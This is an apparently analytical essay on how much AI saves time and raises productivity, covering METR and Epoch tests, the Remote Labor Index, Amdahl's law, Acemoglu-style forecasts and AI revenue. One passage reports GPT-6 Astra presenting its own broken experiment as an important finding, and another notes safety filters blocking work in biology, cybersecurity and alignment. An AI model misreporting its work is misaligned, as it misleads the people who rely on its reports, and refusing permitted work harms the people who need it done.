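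How much AI helps people depends on their familiarity with the material as well as their general skill. The programmers in METR's first trial were all experts, yet AI slowed them more on the work they knew best. A company could therefore see larger gains when experienced staff move to a new project than when they return to an old one. The benefit also depends on whether the help a person needs can be given in writing. Participants in the biology trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show manual skills that a written answer can only describe.

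Unstated quality standards can reduce uplift even when the AI does the central part of a task correctly. Becker and colleagues found preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write working code for the projects in their trial, but left out documentation or tests, or broke formatting rules. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Trials include the time people spend fixing such problems, which benchmark scores leave out.

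Even a trial can miss part of this extra work if it times only the person using the AI. METR's developers counted the time they spent revising their code after a review, but not the reviewer's time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes went back for revision, so some of the time that AI saved one programmer was offset by more work for another.

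## Whether AI output is good enough to accept

Someone has to spend time checking whether an AI's work is good enough to use and, if it isn't, more time repairing or redoing it. AI can therefore get better at a job for years without saving anyone time, then quickly become useful once most of its work is good enough.

### When handing over a task saves time

Trying AI first saves an average of pT − c hours, by the formula given earlier, where p is the chance of a usable result, T is the time the task takes by hand, and c is the time spent instructing the AI and checking its output. Handing over a task is therefore worthwhile only if pT is greater than c. The table applies this rule to a task where T is ten hours and c is two.

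| Chance of a usable result | Average hours with AI | Hours saved | Output per hour (by hand = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 7 | 3.3 |

The break-even point is p = 0.2. Below it, the worker does better without AI, so a model that improves from 0.01 to 0.19 still doesn't help with this task. Above it, each equal improvement in p raises output by more than the last. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 raises output per hour by 57%, while going from 0.5 to 0.9 raises it by 133%.

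Output per hour can jump again when the AI becomes so reliable that people stop checking its work. Suppose that half an hour of the two hours goes on instructions and the rest on checking, and that 99% of results are usable. With checking, the task takes 2.1 hours on average. Without checking, it takes half an hour, plus the time spent fixing the occasional failure that nobody caught. If such a failure takes 50 hours to fix, the average is one hour, and output per hour roughly doubles. If it takes more than 160 hours, as it might in a legal filing or the design of a bridge, the worker saves time on average by continuing to check.

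The rule is too strict where people can repair unusable work. If repairs take five hours instead of ten, even a model with a 10% chance of success lowers the average to 6.5 hours. But people can easily underestimate how long repairs take, as the programmers in METR's first trial may have done.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models against the standards it sets for its own staff. Its article *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how senior researcher Anson Ho tried to hand several tasks to AI in early 2026. A task counted as complete only if Ho would want to use the result in practice, and the AI failed all of them. When asked to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's newsletter and website, it transferred only some of the text and badly mishandled the footnotes. Ho estimated a 10% chance that an AI could do that whole task by the end of 2026, and a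 50% chance by mid-2028.

In October, Epoch published a larger test of six models on 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart write that the tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

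In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. If an employee had submitted the models' work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every one of these tasks. In terms of the rule, p was close to zero, so the work could save time only if repairing it took much less time than starting from scratch.

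Fixing AI output could be slow, because the models may have met mainly the easier criteria. Hong and colleagues found that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A reviewer who read only the conclusions could easily have missed the mistake, and correcting it would have required rerunning the experiment. Fable 5.1 made a more obvious error: its graphic contained too much information to read comfortably, even though it had seen many examples of Epoch's simpler style.

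One task did cross the line. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch removed chart-making from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. The model doesn't need to be perfect, since a person can check a simple chart quickly. (Removing tasks that AI can already do also makes the remaining scores understate its overall usefulness to Epoch.)

No model met the employee standard in Hong's November test, which included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 had scored about eight points above Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gain that would normally take about seven months. The threshold mechanism predicts this result, though the test covers only a few kinds of work at one small organisation with demanding standards.

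### Freelance projects that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a much broader test, made up of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth an average of $600 each. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

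The best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. By July 2026 the best rate was more than six times as high, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The table's last column uses the rule pT > c to show how long a person could spend instructing the agent and checking its work before an 11.5-hour project stopped being worth handing over.

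| Agent | Automation rate | Break-even time for instructing and checking |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 29 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 43 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 58 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 1 hour 49 minutes |

Seventeen minutes is hardly enough to write a brief and inspect an architect's drawings, but almost two hours might be enough for many projects. Delegating a project therefore went from almost always a waste of time to sometimes worthwhile. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they probably understate what the best agents can do now.

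The first reports in July gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would still have been 14.6%, well above any other model's. The Center for AI Safety has since changed the figure to 15.8% without explaining why. Accepting 38 of 240 projects would give that rate, so the evaluators may have completed the remaining projects. With so few successes, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 21%.

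The comparison between models is less fair than it looks in the table. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, and the other two new models only $50. The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 more because it charges more per token, and set the limits so that agents would not reach them on too many projects. The three newest models also had better tools than earlier ones, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center found that this criticism helped turn extra spending into better work, but it has not yet measured how the automation rate changes with the budget.

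The commercial value of acceptable output depends on what it costs to produce. If Fable 5 used its full budget on every project, each one a client would accept would cost about $950, more than the average price of $600. The true cost is lower because many projects finish under the limit. But the calculation leaves out clients' time, including the time needed to identify the 16% of projects worth accepting.

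Training compute grows about threefold in eight months. If it had caused the whole sixfold rise in the automation rate, the elasticity would be about 1.7, which is much better than proportionate. With effective compute, which also counts better training methods, the elasticity is about 0.7, with a range of 0.5 to 1.2. Even these lower figures include gains that came from better tools and larger budgets rather than from compute. The trend also cannot last long, because another sixfold rise would take the rate to 100%.

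Each project either passes or fails, but the number accepted has risen without one sudden leap, from 6 to 10, then 20, then 38. Projects have different thresholds, which models reach at different times. Similarly, a large employer could switch some tasks to AI abruptly while its total savings grow more smoothly.

A project's difficulty for people was a poor guide to whether AI agents would pass it. Success on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a professional needed, whereas in coding, longer tasks are usually harder for AI. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at some work that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music. The longest projects may therefore be the most worthwhile to hand over, if checking time grows more slowly than project length.

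### Can AI do the checking?

If AI could check work cheaply and accurately, c would fall and even unreliable models would become more useful. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened each piece of work in professional software and decided whether a client would accept it. The Center adjusted the judge until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3%, then used it to judge work from two newer models.

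The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8% and 8.3%. Even if the judge accepted every project that the human evaluators did, at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted, and 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects, were not good enough.

In one case, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce a realistic picture of its 3D model. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and malformed, and a reviewer had to open the 3D file to notice. An AI that can't use 3D software well enough to do the job also struggles to check the work. The AI judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help researchers track progress but not replace a client's approval.

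### Tests with other standards of acceptance

GDPval, an OpenAI test that also compares AI's work with professionals', gives a much more favourable picture. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference to the content and context of the tasks. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that models seemed to succeed on GDPval when they were given the brief, the data and the formatting rules. They appeared to do less well in occupations that require building relationships over time or working out what a client really wants.

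In the rule above, c includes preparing that material. If a manager has to spend three hours collecting data and writing precise instructions, a model that does the remaining hour's work perfectly saves at most an hour. A test that supplies the material in advance leaves out those three hours of preparation.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) extend part of this criticism to the Remote Labor Index. They expect real usefulness to improve as scores on both tests rise. But the tasks in both are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not show that AI could do a whole job.

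The coding company Cognition had more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects write the tasks for its FrontierCode benchmark and define what they would be willing to merge, meaning add to the project. They spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a submission earns points for each criterion it meets but scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker. A change that meets 90% of the criteria but would break the project therefore scores zero, rather than the 90% a simple average would give it.

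In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026. This was the best score in Anthropic's comparison. It is three times Fable 5's rate on the Remote Labor Index, but the two percentages measure different things. Fable 5.2 is also a newer model, and coding gives an AI clearer feedback than Remote Labor Index work such as jewellery design or animation.

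Acceptance can also be rare in fields where intelligence is especially valuable. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports results on 206 difficult tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model when the test launched on 1 November, scored 12%. Within the month, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 reached 16.4%. Safety filters accounted for some of the lost points by blocking work in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. The paper also ranks the models without those fields because a refusal is little evidence of a model's intelligence, though it is as useless as a wrong answer to a customer who needs the work done.

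### Reliability across repeated tries

Whether people can stop checking a model's output depends on how consistently the model succeeds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 groups of four closely related questions. Under its strictest measure, a model passes a group only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

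The table compares this measure with ordinary accuracy. The last column shows what the strict score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
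| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

Opus 5.5 trails Astra by less than 7 points on a single try but by 29 points when it has to be right every time. Both models are right every time much more often than they would be if their errors were independent, because their mistakes are concentrated on certain questions. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model always gets wrong and the rest to questions that it sometimes gets right.

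Even consistent failures are hard for users to learn to avoid, because failing one question only weakly predicted failure on the other three in its group. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any errors had them on just one question, while the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A worker who has seen a model succeed on several nearly identical tasks still can't be sure it will succeed on the next one.

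People also make mistakes. They answered 90.8% of the exam's original questions correctly, a lower score than any of the four models in the table got on a single try across the full exam. They scored lower even though the question selection favoured them: the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed and at least three of four people had solved. Each person tried a question only once, so the figure doesn't show whether people would be more consistent than models. An employer choosing between people and models would need to know how often each makes errors and how hard those errors are to catch.

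More inference compute can make a model more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. Models could nearly always answer at least one question in a group at both low and high reasoning effort. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right all 16 times on only 35.3% of groups at low effort, compared with 67.6% at maximum effort. The benefit varied greatly by type of question. Extra reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. About 73% of all the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, so longer reasoning alone may do little for work such as floor plans and animation, where an AI has to see its own mistakes to fix them.

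## From time saved on tasks to company results and economic growth

AI often saves a lot of time on individual tasks. A review cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found productivity gains of 20% to 60% in most controlled studies, and 15% to 30% in most experiments at real workplaces. But a 30% gain on one task doesn't make a whole company 30% more productive. AI speeds up only part of most jobs, and many employers have yet to adopt it or are still reorganising work around it.

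### The parts of a job that stay slow

In the 1960s the computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program runs if engineers speed up only part of it. Amdahl's law also applies to jobs. If AI does a share s of a job f times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/f)

Suppose an analyst spends 30% of a 40-hour week writing reports, and AI makes the writing ten times as fast. The 12 hours of writing shrink to 1.2, but the other 28 hours stay the same. The week's work now takes 29.2 hours, so the analyst is 1.37 times as fast overall.

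| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

Returns diminish quickly if better models only get faster at tasks they already do. A 1% increase in writing speed initially raises the analyst's overall speed by about 0.3%, but by only 0.04% once writing is ten times as fast. A model that can also do another 30% of the job ten times as fast is far more valuable, raising the overall speedup from 1.37 to 2.17.

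In a study of conversations with its model Claude, Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector who may write reports faster with AI but still has to travel to the house. Software developers in the study used Claude to write and test code, but Anthropic saw no meaningful use of it for supervising other engineers. As AI speeds up other tasks, those like travel and supervision take up a growing share of the job.

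Amdahl's law assumes that an employer always wants the different parts of a job in the same proportions. If reports become cheap, though, the analyst's employer may want more of them. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. If labour is the only input, the total gain is

((1 − s) + s·f^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

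With σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law, and the analyst's gain is 1.37-fold. The gain rises to 1.58-fold with σ = 0.5, about twofold as σ approaches 1, and 3.7-fold with σ = 2. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use σ = 0.5 for tasks across the whole economy, but note that published estimates range from below to above 1. Forecasters can therefore agree on how much time AI saves and still disagree about what the savings are worth.

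### Adoption and the productivity J-curve

AI can't raise a company's productivity until the company uses it. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) cites official figures for Canada, where only 6.1% of businesses used AI to make their products or serve customers in spring 2024. The share doubled to 12.2% by spring 2025 and reached 19.2% by spring 2026. In finance and in information and cultural industries, roughly four in ten businesses used it.

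A productivity gain on some tasks can be much smaller when averaged across the workforce. As a rough example, suppose AI raises output per hour by 25% on the tasks where people use it. If those tasks take up a third of a worker's time, Amdahl's law gives a gain of 7% for the whole job. If a fifth of workers use AI in this way, the gain across the workforce is 1.4%. Spread over three years, that is less than half a percentage point a year.

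Wider adoption would increase the total, but perhaps not in proportion. The first companies to adopt AI may be those with the most to gain, so later adopters may gain less. Agyekum argues that forecasts differ so much partly because some assume everyone will gain as much as the early adopters. Agyekum has designed a method for measuring whether returns diminish as companies use AI more, but has so far tried it only on simulated companies.

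Companies also have to pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Imagine a company of 100 people that assigns ten of them to rebuild its procedures around AI. It sells 10% less for the same hours of work, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten people are producing something valuable, but official statistics mostly don't count new procedures as output. If the company later produces 20% more than it originally did, its productivity will have dipped before rising, roughly in the shape of a J. (Economists have offered a similar explanation for why computers took so long to show up in productivity statistics in the 1980s.)

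The J-curve makes disappointing early results hard to interpret, because they could come before a large gain or from a technology with little to offer. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu is wary of assuming that the gain will follow. In June, Fortune (2026) reported his view that widespread automation can still add little to productivity if each improvement is marginal or the cost of integrating AI uses up the savings.

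### Acemoglu's estimate, factor by factor

In 2024 Acemoglu published a forecast of how much AI would add to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. He used a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten, under which a small fall in the cost of a task raises the economy's productivity by the percentage saved multiplied by the task's share of GDP. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a result about ten times as high. The table gives both sets of inputs, taken from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

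| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving on each task | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's first two factors imply that companies will use AI for 4.6% of the economy. AI cuts labour costs there by 27%, and labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the total cost of those tasks falls by about 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives the 0.66%. An earlier version of the paper had 0.71%, which Acemoglu reduced to 0.55% to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

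Most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from different estimates of how much of the economy AI will affect. Aghion and Bunel's first two factors together are 6.5 times as large as Acemoglu's, while their cost saving is only 1.5 times as large. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from an estimate that generative AI could automate work that earns 40% of labour income, almost twice Acemoglu's share.

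More compute could raise several of the four factors, although none of them measures compute. A better model might handle more kinds of tasks, make more of them profitable to automate and save more time on each. Raising each of the first three factors by a quarter would nearly double the total. Experiments like Merali's measure only the third factor, time saved per task.

The formula leaves out possible gains from new tasks, because a task that doesn't exist yet has no share of GDP to multiply. Acemoglu told Fortune that AI could be more valuable if it let workers do things they couldn't do before, instead of speeding up what they already do.

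Acemoglu's inputs also reflect what was known about AI in early 2024. A later revision of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports an October 2026 interview in which Acemoglu acknowledged that agentic AI had arrived faster than expected but maintained that companies were still slow to adopt it in production.

### How Merali reaches 20%

Merali used a version of Acemoglu's formula to extend the experimental results to the whole US economy. The calculation in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* is

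0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9%

The first number is the share of tasks that AI could affect and the last is labour's share of the cost, both from Acemoglu's work. The middle number, a productivity gain of 175%, combines two findings from Merali's experiment. Workers with AI earned 81% more per minute than those without, and newer models cut task time by 8% a year. After five years, a task would take 0.92^5, or 66%, of its present time, so a worker with AI would be 1.81/0.66, or 2.75, times as productive as one without it. Merali uses this five-year figure as the average for the decade.

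Merali's calculation leaves out Acemoglu's 23% for the share of tasks that are profitable to automate. Merali assumes that automation will be profitable for every task AI could affect, because running a model costs so little compared with a professional's wages. This assumption affects the result more than either of the other changes. With the same labour share in both calculations, Merali's result is 28 times Acemoglu's, for the following reasons.

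| Change from Acemoglu's calculation | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Starting gain of 81% instead of 27% | 3.0 times as large |
| Five years of better models | 2.2 times as large |
| All affected tasks profitable to automate, instead of 23% | 4.3 times as large |

With the 23% restored, Merali's estimate falls from 19.9% to 4.6%.

Leaving the factor out is partly defensible. Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision, where a company may have to build a costly system for each task. A chatbot subscription costs far less, and the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling. But if a company has to connect AI to its records, retrain staff and check the results, many tasks may remain unprofitable to do with AI even when the model costs almost nothing. The right value is probably between 23% and 100%, which leaves a range from 4.6% to 19.9% before considering any other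 problem.

Acemoglu's 27% and Merali's 175% also can't be compared directly, because the first is a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%, and the second is extra output per minute, which has no upper limit. Someone who produces 175% more per minute, or 2.75 times as much, needs 64% less time for each piece of work, so 64% is the figure to compare with Acemoglu's 27%.

| Version of Merali's calculation | Productivity gain over a decade |
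|---|---|
| As published | 19.9% |
| With 23% of affected tasks profitable | 4.6% |
| With the gain expressed as a cost saving | 7.2% |
| With both changes | 1.7% |

For gains this large, the choice of unit implies an assumption about substitution. Multiplying a task's share by the extra output per minute is correct if σ is 2, meaning people buy much more of whatever AI makes cheap. Multiplying by the cost saving instead is close to Amdahl's law, where σ is 0. Korinek's σ of 0.5 is nearer to the cost-saving case, so 7.2% seems a better estimate than 19.9%, even if every affected task is profitable to automate.

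The published 19.9% estimate also depends on the choice of year. It uses the fifth year's models, but an estimate of the economy's productivity after ten years should arguably use the tenth year's, which would raise it to about 36%. The same change would raise the estimate based on cost savings only from 7.2% to 8.6%, because AI would already have removed most of the cost.

Even the published version implies low returns to compute. Merali's formula gives a gain of 9.2% with no improvement in models and 19.9% after five years of progress. Over those five years, training compute would increase about 8,400-fold at the 6.1-fold annual growth that Merali uses. If compute caused all of that progress, the elasticity of AI's contribution to the economy with respect to compute would be about 0.1. It could be higher if better models also widened the range of tasks that AI can do, which Merali holds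 at 19.9%.

### Anthropic's estimates

Anthropic reached a similar headline figure with a different method. It had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic weighted the savings by how much of each occupation's time goes to each task and by the occupation's share of all US wages. It counted no savings for tasks that didn't appear in the conversations.

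Anthropic estimates that current models could add 1.8% a year to US labour productivity, or output per hour, for ten years. That compounds to 19.5%, close to Merali's 19.9%. But Anthropic's estimate for TFP, which is what Acemoglu's formula measures, is only 1.1% a year, or about 11% over the decade. Because Anthropic also assumes that models don't improve, this 11% is best compared with Merali's 9.2%. Both calculations assume that everyone who could benefit from AI uses it, which explains much of why their results are so much higher than Acemoglu's.

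Anthropic calls the estimate an exercise, not a prediction. It could be too low, because Anthropic's models have improved a great deal since the study. It could also be too high, because Claude had no access to work that people did after a conversation ended, such as checking a report or rewriting it. Suppose AI cuts a 90-minute task to 18 minutes, but the user then spends 36 minutes correcting the result. The time saved falls from 80% to 40%. Anthropic's method uses the logarithm of the time ratio, so if every task were like this, the annual gain would fall from 1.8% to about 0.6%.

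Claude's time estimates partly track how long tasks actually take. On 1,000 real software tasks, they had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the time developers took, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. This test checked only whether Claude could judge how long work takes without AI, not how much time people spend fixing AI's output. Anthropic acknowledges that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, and sometimes none.

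Korinek and colleagues, at the Anthropic Institute, have since modelled three possible futures without assigning them probabilities. The table combines their results for 2030 with details from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario | Share of tasks done with AI | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | Little change |
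| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher | Nearly 12% |

Between the modest and substantial scenarios, the share of tasks triples but the GDP gain rises fivefold, mainly because Korinek's team also assumes a larger saving on each task. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15% a year by 2030. These are much steeper returns than Merali's experiment suggests, but they come from assumptions about how far AI spreads and how well it works, not from measurements of what better models have achieved.

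*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because they expect different economic effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Two experts could therefore agree on how much the next thousandfold increase in compute would raise test scores and still make very different forecasts of economic growth.

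### What economic data show so far

US productivity growth is respectable but shows no clear sign of an AI boom. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in nonfarm businesses that quarter, but only 0.3% in manufacturing. Quarterly figures vary a lot, however. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the full year to the third quarter, which equals the average since 1947.

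The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates that productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle. AI may have contributed, but the comparison can't show how much, because the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT was released. Growth in the latest year was no faster than the cycle's average, even though AI use rose and the models improved greatly.

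This is fairly strong evidence against a very large effect so far, because if AI were already adding 1.8 points a year, growth without it would have to be close to zero. It is weak evidence against a small effect. By the Stone Center's calculation, Korinek's modest scenario adds 0.12 points a year to TFP and the substantial one adds 0.51. Ordinary variation in productivity growth could easily hide an effect as small as the modest one, and in Korinek's model the scenarios hardly diverge before 2028.

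Most evidence on employment also points to small effects. Korinek and colleagues describe the impact on the labour market so far as "relatively muted", even though AI use has grown rapidly. According to Acemoglu, as reported by Fortune in August 2026, there is little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and employment in customer service has barely changed. Agyekum cites a study of Danish administrative records by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found that adopting chatbots had small effects on workers' earnings and hours. That study covers chatbots, so it can't rule out larger effects from the agents that many companies are starting to use.

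Freelance work has changed more visibly. An early study of an online platform, summarised by its researchers for Brookings, found that freelancers in occupations more exposed to generative AI had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after new AI tools came out in 2022. Experienced freelancers did especially badly. These results suggest that AI can affect pay quickly where clients hire for one task at a time and don't have to reorganise a company first. Lower earnings don't mean that AI created less value, because clients may have got the same work for less money.

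Some evidence suggests that AI helps companies grow. Among the studies Agyekum reviews, Tania Babina and colleagues found that US companies that invested more in AI grew faster, mainly by developing new products. The gains were concentrated among larger companies. Dirk Czarnitzki and colleagues found that German companies using AI were more productive. Both studies concern earlier kinds of AI, and neither measures whether twice as much AI brings twice the benefit.

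### Revenue compared with compute

Customer spending is the best evidence that value keeps pace with compute. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, according to The Next Web. Their combined revenue grew about 5.5-fold.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Revenue grew slightly faster. Dividing the logarithm of revenue's growth factor by that of capacity gives an elasticity of about 1.1, more than ten times the elasticity for time saved in Merali's experiments. Using the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity instead gives an elasticity of about 1.8.

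Looking at the companies separately makes this less convincing. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold, while its spending on compute grows about fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. For OpenAI, both figures are close to threefold. If revenue mainly reflects what compute can do, two companies that sell similar products should get similar returns. The difference suggests that Anthropic also gained from winning customers in a fast-growing market. Ord warns against inferring returns to compute from revenue because of influences like this.

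Accounting rules also affect the comparison. Anthropic counts sales through its partners in full, and OpenAI does not. Press reports in October put the difference at about $20 billion a year for OpenAI. Counting Anthropic's sales OpenAI's way would lower its reported revenue and give its very rapid growth less weight in the combined figure. The global capacity estimate also covers all AI chips, including those that other companies use. Chips that train new models or run models for free users don't bring in revenue directly.

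Falling prices create a larger problem. The price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about 13-fold each year, so the same spending could buy 13 times as much of last year's quality. In that sense, the amount of AI work people buy has grown far more than 5.5-fold. But each extra unit is probably worth less, since customers presumably started with the uses they valued most. Revenue can therefore stay flat while usefulness grows, or grow quickly because customers pay extra for the newest model.

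The AI market in China shows how far the price of AI can differ from its usefulness. Stewart summarises research by Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu, who found that six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. A company that runs such a model on its own computers may get great value from it without paying the developer.

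Some revenue may also represent little value. A company's spending on AI trials adds to a developer's sales even if the company later abandons most of those trials. Since developers usually charge by the token, they can earn more from an agent that fails at a long task than from one that quickly completes a short one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made an operating profit in the third quarter, so sales don't yet show that customers would pay what the service costs to provide.

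Other benefits never appear in revenue. Millions of people use free chatbots to plan a trip, understand a medical letter or help a child with homework. Korinek and colleagues leave such household uses out of their model because they lie largely outside GDP. Subscriptions may also be worth much more to customers than they cost. A lawyer who saves ten hours a month with a $20 subscription adds only $20 to the developer's sales.

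AI revenue can grow rapidly while productivity data remain weak because that revenue is still small compared with the economy. By Ho and Wu's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualised revenue of about $105 billion from customers around the world. US GDP is more than $30 trillion, about 300 times as much. Even if all those customers were in the United States and got value worth twice what they paid, the net benefit would be about a third of one percent of GDP.

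The small starting point also limits how long such growth can last. If revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would exceed $13 trillion after three years, more than 40% of current US GDP. By then, either AI would be doing a large part of the economy's work, or revenue would have stopped growing as fast as compute.

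## What faster computers delivered before, and software bloat

Computing power was growing exponentially long before large language models. Weather services, oil companies and chess programmers multiplied their computing power for decades, and their records show how much each increase improved the results. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) gathered such records for five fields in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*.

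### Gains in five fields

Thompson's team plotted performance in each field against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line. The slope gives the improvement associated with each tenfold increase in power.

| Field | Observations | Improvement per tenfold increase | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
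| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

Exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear improvement, the same pattern seen in AI benchmark scores. One reason, in chess, is that a program chooses a move by examining the positions that could follow, and their number multiplies with each move it looks ahead. If each player has ten possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. Similarly, doubling a weather model's resolution takes about eight times as much computation.

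On the same data, Thompson and colleagues estimate elasticities of 0.02 to 0.11, well below the 0.25 to 0.4 that economists find for physical capital and national output. The estimates for the two games are low partly because they use Elo ratings, which, like ECI scores, have no natural zero. An extra 242 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by about four, so the elasticity for chess is 0.05 when measured in Elo points but 0.6 when measured in odds.

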